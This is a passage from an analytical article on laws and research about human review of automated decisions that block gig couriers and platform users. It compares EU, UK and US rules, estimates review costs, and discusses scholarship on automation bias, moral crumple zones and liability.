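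| Review depends on the risk or type of use | A 2025 Kentucky law on the public sector | Someone looks only if her type of case requires it |
| Businesses must "preserve the use of in-person assistance" | Some bills | She can talk to someone who may be unable to reopen the account |

A "final" decision-maker who has no new information may contribute very little. Khan also found bills under which any human review, even a cursory one, exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI. An early version of another California bill, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept the software's recommendation.

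### Rules that give software more room

The platform directive requires a person to decide, but the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would make it easier for companies to rely on the GDPR's exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. Critics could no longer object that an employee could make the decision instead.

People could still ask for human intervention afterwards, so the change might have made little difference to Foodinho, which did not offer couriers this safeguard. In a country that has adopted the platform directive, a person would still have to decide on a courier's account. Someone banned from Instagram has no equivalent protection. The Commission cannot change the GDPR without the European Parliament and the national governments, and the present article applies until they agree on a text.

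Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, generally lets companies make significant decisions by software alone. They must tell people about such a decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. The Act defines a decision as solely automated when it involves "no meaningful human involvement", which puts the idea behind the 2018 European test into law. But ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

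Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A British courier may therefore have more protection if software blocks him after a failed face match than if it blocks him over missing meals.

### The same Friday night under five sets of rules

The table assumes that the company suspects the courier of fraud and that software alone would otherwise block her.

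| Rules | Who must look, and when | At what | If nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform directive, once a country has adopted it | A person, before the block | Not specified, but the company must give written reasons that day | Possible fine and compensation |
| GDPR today | A person before the block, unless an exception applies; otherwise on request | Her side of the story and, under the 2018 guidelines, all relevant data | Complaint to the regulator or a lawsuit |
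| GDPR as the Commission would change it | A person on request, if the block is necessary for the contract | Her side of the story | As today |
| UK law since 2026 | A person on request | Her response to the decision | Complaint to the regulator or a lawsuit |
| Seattle | Someone who can reinstate her certifies the records by the time of the block; the investigation can take 14 days | Evidence of each incident and any mitigating circumstances | The city can investigate the procedure, and she can sue |

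Only the directive clearly requires a person to make the decision before the courier loses the weekend's work. Even then, the reviewer might look only at the three complaints and approve the block. If the reviewer called her first, she could explain about the lobby.

### Cost, speed and fraud

Platforms object that such rules are expensive and slow. Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, vetoed the city's ride-hailing law partly because he expected a costly new bureaucracy, but the council overrode the veto.

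If each review took five minutes, reviewing Foodinho's 53,861 blocks in 2022 would have taken about 4,500 hours, or less than three full-time employees working 1,700 hours a year. Keeping one person on duty around the clock would require at least five. For a platform of that size, most of the expense comes from covering nights and weekends, not from the number of cases. A small platform would need almost as many people for far fewer couriers, so a shared review service might make sense if its staff had the authority to decide.

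Speed matters most when someone may be in danger. Uber and Lyft argued that New York's law would keep unsafe drivers on the road, including some accused of sexual misconduct, although the law has an exception for egregious misconduct. The EU directive has no such exception to Article 10(5), so if a customer reports an assault at 2 a.m., the platform needs someone awake who can block the courier immediately. This is a reasonable requirement for a company that sends people to customers' homes at that hour.

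A short delay costs much less in fraud cases. If a dishonest courier steals three €25 meals an hour and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to decide, the company loses one more meal. An innocent courier who earns €12 an hour loses €180 if software blocks her until Monday and she misses 15 hours of work, but only €4 if a reviewer clears her after 20 minutes. For a company with staff on duty, the directive's ban on blocking first may therefore be stricter than it needs to be. Its main benefit is that a company without weekend staff can't leave couriers locked out until Monday.

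Uber also says that Seattle's ordinance has kept problematic couriers on its platform for longer and harmed thousands of orders, according to Legal Newsline. To judge this claim, the city would need to know how many orders Uber delivered in total, how many went wrong before 2025, and how many couriers kept their accounts because an investigation cleared them. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them.

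## Does requiring a human reviewer strengthen accountability or weaken it?

Several researchers think that laws that require a person to review a courier's account before it is blocked can backfire, even though they seem an obvious improvement on letting software act alone. The reviewer may take the blame for a system they did not control, or their involvement may make bad software look respectable.

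### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator protects the technology by taking the blame when the system fails.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, although a stalling aircraft needs its nose down. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air became so steep that the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became plausible again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could tell from his own control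 stick what the other was doing.

American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly as long as it gave the pilots enough time to take over. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes and that automation has made flying safer, but she objects that the pilots kept all the responsibility after much of the control had moved to software.

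Elish's article deals with public blame, not legal liability, and includes a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a widely reported accident, when few facts are known.

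On platforms, the public rarely learns who the reviewer was. Uber blamed human error for the mishandling of Pa Edrissa Manjang's complaint, and Foodinho did the same for its message to a dead courier, but neither company named an employee. Blaming human error still diverted attention from the people who had designed the process. Discord, however, blamed its own bug and said its reviewers had been right, so companies don't always behave as Elish's theory suggests.

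### A token reviewer as a legal advantage

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) explains how a company can benefit from what he calls quasi-automation, in which a human reviewer approves whatever the software proposes. Legal restrictions on fully automated decisions may no longer apply once the company adds this reviewer, and the reviewer can become liable for decisions that the software effectively made.

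Facebook's content moderation is one of his examples. Software ranked complaints by criteria such as how many users had complained, how urgent the matter seemed and whether the media had reported it. A moderator then had a few seconds to judge the post, and another algorithm checked the moderators' answers for consistency. Some of his evidence is anecdotal, including reports that dozens of users had to complain before anyone at Facebook looked at a post.

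He proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Four concern the reviewer's time, qualifications, information and authority. The other three are whether the reviewer gets support for stressful work, whether the person has to adapt to the system or the system to the person, and how much legal liability the reviewer carries. Liability is especially revealing, because a company that makes someone liable for decisions they have only seconds to consider may mainly want somebody to blame.

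The SCHUFA ruling and the Amsterdam appeal judgment against Uber have since narrowed this loophole. Wagner would close it by applying the rules for full automation to quasi-automation too. Companies would then gain nothing from a token reviewer, and he hopes they would give reviewers more time and training to avoid the stricter rules.

### Whether people can do the job

Even a company that takes review seriously may ask too much of its reviewers. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume people can recognise when the software is wrong, but Green found that most research contradicts this.

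Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Explaining the software's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

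Expertise does not solve the problem either. The EDPS paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Wrong suggestions made the radiologists much less accurate, however experienced they were.

Green concludes that oversight requirements make flawed systems look safe and let the people who chose those systems escape responsibility. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed the investigation rather than the software, though he admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

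Green's evidence applies to some platform tasks better than others. A judge has to predict what a defendant will do, and nobody can look up the answer. A moderator looking at a Minecraft inventory flagged as child abuse can see that the flag is wrong. This helps explain why YouTube's reviewers can clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. Someone who has to decide from a fraud score whether a courier stole a meal is in a position closer to the judge's, though calling the courier may help them find out.

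Green mentions some evidence on the other side from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. He considers it an open question how much improvements in design could help. But he argues that even perfect oversight would legitimise tools that governments should not use at all, such as police facial recognition.

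Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, test it with the people who will use it and obtain public approval before adopting it. An agency can do without an algorithm that fails, but TikTok receives far too many uploads to do without software. For platforms, the most useful part of Green's proposal is the test, because a company would have to show that its reviewers catch errors before it could present human review as a safeguard.

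The timing of that test matters because reliance can grow with use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which, over time, people relied more on AI assistants that gave direct answers than on those that helped them think a problem through. When a direct-answer assistant later gave wrong advice, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. He adds that productivity targets make deference rational, since questioning the system takes time.

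Spatola's essay gives no figures for the size of these effects. If they also occur among moderators, a company that tests its reviewers only in their first week will overestimate how many errors they catch a year later. An automated system that saves time may also gradually weaken the human review that was supposed to make it acceptable.

### What a person can add

Unions are among the strongest defenders of human review, as long as the reviewer has real power. Khan calls the new American laws a hard-won victory against total automation. A federal bill from 2025 would let health workers override software whenever they think that is best for the patient, and a 2026 bill in California would protect them from liability when an AI system causes harm. Together, the bills would largely answer Elish's objection, because workers would gain control without taking the blame for the system. Unions also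 want to protect their members' jobs, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

A reviewer can notice things the software was not built to use. If the software has no data on thefts from a lobby, it may record every courier who delivers there as at fault, whereas a person can ask what happened and call the building's manager.

A reviewer can also listen and give reasons. Clyde is critical of human-in-the-loop systems, but he thinks people want a human involved because they reach decisions together partly by arguing and persuading. Chatbots can now discuss a decision too, so conversation alone is a weaker reason for human review than it was when he wrote this in 2021, but the courier still needs someone who can act on what she says.

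Courts and regulators can question a reviewer years after a decision. *The Three Year Test*, a commentary from the business school IMD, argues that people can answer for a decision only if they understood the context and could have chosen differently. A reviewer who took three seconds to approve blocking a courier can confirm that they clicked but probably can't explain why the courier deserved to be blocked.

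A duty to review also gives outsiders something to inspect. If human involvement had made no legal difference, Uber and Foodinho would not have had to prove that their reviews were meaningful. Green is right that requiring review can give false comfort, but in these cases the requirement also exposed reviews that the companies could not substantiate.

Most of the evidence that better design helps comes from other fields:

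- In experiments, people made better use of an algorithm when they first had to reach a preliminary decision of their own.
- Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this as a way to keep reviewers alert.
- People who encounter the software's failures during training show less automation bias.
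- Two reviewers who judge a case separately can't simply copy each other, as the second may do after seeing the first one's verdict.

A platform would have to check whether these methods also work for its own moderators, and the methods would slow those moderators down. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that software can produce another decision cheaply, but a disputed decision still needs a person's attention.

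### Checking the system instead of every case

Some researchers propose that experts supervise the software as a whole. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* notes that many troubling outcomes occur when a system works exactly as its designers intended. A moderator can restore a photograph, but usually can't change the threshold that triggered its removal or the rule behind that threshold.

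Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman develop this idea for the Digital Services Act in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Their legal argument rests partly on the Act's introductory notes, which call for human review of complaint systems that use automation but don't require a person to review every complaint.

Under their proposal, a smaller, better-paid group of policy experts would examine representative samples of decisions. The experts would need to understand why the software flagged a post, and their feedback would improve the software. If it misclassified news about terrorism as terrorist propaganda, for example, they could identify features that distinguish the two. They would also concentrate on current risks, such as political misinformation before a close election.

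Reviewing a sample of decisions can reveal a lot about the system while directly helping very few people. Facebook and Instagram received 15.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. If software decided all of them and got 5% wrong, it would make about 765,000 mistakes. The experts could estimate that error rate to within about half a percentage point by reviewing a random sample of 10,000, but they would find only about 500 of the mistakes. A person would review just one complaint in 1,530.

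If the 500 mistakes have a common cause, the company can correct thousands of others at once. Repairing the software does not restore posts already removed, so the company has to go back and restore them. One-off mistakes outside the sample stay uncorrected.

Griffin and Stallman recognise this drawback for the most serious decisions. They argue that anyone who would completely lose access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a person and communicate with them, with exceptions for cases such as spam. The California nurse whom Meta accused of child exploitation would therefore be able to speak to a reviewer, while the Colombian user who lost one comment would probably have to rely on the sample.

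They also argue that reviewing every contested decision would be impractical, but at five minutes per complaint, the largest platforms would together need roughly 3,800 reviewers, about a quarter of the 15,000 moderators Griffin and Stallman count at Facebook alone. Their concern about the quality of hurried reviews is more persuasive. A platform could combine the two approaches by having people decide complaints while experts look for patterns in them.

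The experts would also need the power to act on what they find. A company could set a maximum error rate for each rule and let the experts switch off a tool that exceeds it, without asking the managers whose costs would rise. Outside auditors could repeat the sampling. The EDPS describes proposals to limit auditors' terms, so that they don't grow too close to the companies they check, and to publish tests of human oversight.

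### How much the person contributes

"Human in the loop" can describe anything from an employee with a stop button to a reviewer in a long exchange with the software. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these arrangements using ideas from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can calculate.

One formal model treats the software as a machine that can pause and ask an outside source a question. Mathematicians call such a source an oracle. Here the oracle is a person, represented by a function *f* that gives the answer *f*(*w*) to question *w*. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different results. Stopping the machine altogether does not count as a result.

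| Type | Real questions | Example with a courier's account |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Software proposes a block, and an employee can only let it happen or cancel it |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the answer is the result | Software presents the evidence, and an employee chooses between a warning, a short block and closure |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | An employee adds the courier's explanation, the software looks for similar thefts, and they continue from there |

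The classification draws attention to whether a reviewer's answer has any effect. Discord's reviewers had less influence than even trivial monitoring allows, since the bans stayed in place after they had cleared the accounts. But "trivial" is misleading in some cases, because an employee who can only cancel a block may still save a courier's income. A careful employee with only that power is also more useful than a careless colleague with more options. The classification also leaves out time and training, which the paper covers in a separate list of ways human review fails.

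Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because the person can contribute knowledge at several stages and spot problems early, but they argue that it comes with an unavoidable trade-off. With endpoint action, it is easy to identify who made the final decision, though that person may have seen only an unexplained score. Involved interaction shows the person more of the software's intermediate steps but makes it harder to establish afterwards whose contribution caused a mistake. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different sequences of answers, and each answer can change what the software does next.

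"Unavoidable" may be too strong. If the company keeps a log and the exact version of the software, an investigator can rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the result changes. This won't settle every case, because a different answer might have led the employee to ask something else. But a court often needs to know only whether the company ignored important evidence, not exactly how much each step contributed.

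### Fewer mistakes, or someone to answer for them

The dispute is clearer if one separates whether review reduces errors from whether it makes someone responsible for those that remain. Suppose the software at each of two delivery companies wrongly flags 100 couriers a month for blocking. At the first, anonymous freelancers clear 70 of them, but nobody records who confirmed the other 30 or why. At the second, a named manager approves all 100 blocks without reading the cases. Couriers are much better off at the first company, but blocked couriers can more easily find someone to hold responsible at the second.

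Ayesha, the anonymous reviewer in Gray and Suri's story, works in the first kind of system. A 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows the second pattern. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not recognise her as a pedestrian. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact. Elish adds that the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were off while Uber's software was driving.

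The employee had been looking down, possibly at her phone, so she was partly to blame. She alone faced criminal liability, but her presence had not prevented the accident, and punishing her could not fix the software.

Green's evidence mainly concerns errors, while Elish writes about responsibility. A company can therefore address one problem without addressing the other. Better training might help reviewers catch more mistakes but still leave them to take the blame for the ones they miss, and a law that protects reviewers from blame does not help them spot a false match.

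### Making the company liable whatever the reviewer did

One direct way to assign responsibility is to make the company liable for a wrongful decision regardless of who or what made it. A courier would have to show that the block was wrong, but not whether the software, the reviewer or the manager who set the threshold caused it.

Courts have faced similar uncertainty in British asbestos cases, where workers who developed a deadly cancer often could not prove which of several employers had exposed them to the fibres that caused it. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2006 ruling that made each employer pay in proportion to the worker's exposure there. Parliament changed the law the same year so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the responsible employers. Chiodo and colleagues suggest courts could take a similar approach to failures of human review, instead of treating the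 reviewer as the obvious culprit.

Aviation offers a model for how to treat reviewers. Wagner points to a 2014 EU regulation that promotes a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but can still be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Under a similar rule, a moderator who misreads a post under a quota of a few seconds would not be punished, though one who sells access to banned accounts still could be.

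Liability would also make token review a cost with no benefit to the company. Suppose software flags 100 couriers, ten of them wrongly, and each wrongful block costs a courier €180. Reviewing every case for five minutes, at €20 an hour, costs about €167. If the reviewers catch six of the ten mistakes, the company avoids €1,080 in compensation. If they approve every block, it owes the ten couriers €1,800 and still has to pay the reviewers.

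This works only if couriers claim the money. If 3% of them do, about the share of YouTube creators who appealed removals in 2020, the same review saves an average of only €32, and skipping it is cheaper. The company breaks even when about 15% claim. A law could solve this by requiring the company to pay automatically whenever it finds a mistake, but the company would then have a reason not to look for mistakes. Having outsiders check a sample of decisions would make it harder for the company to leave mistakes unfound.

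A company liable only for wrongful blocks could also become too lenient with dangerous couriers, so it would have to be liable for ignoring credible reports of violence too. On social media, the harm is often harder to measure in money. A seller can calculate lost income, but most people can't put a figure on a deleted comment or ten years of family photographs.

If a platform falsely accused someone of sharing child abuse material, compensation would not be enough. The platform would also have to withdraw the accusation and correct any report it had sent to the authorities. A person with the power to do both would first have to look at the picture.
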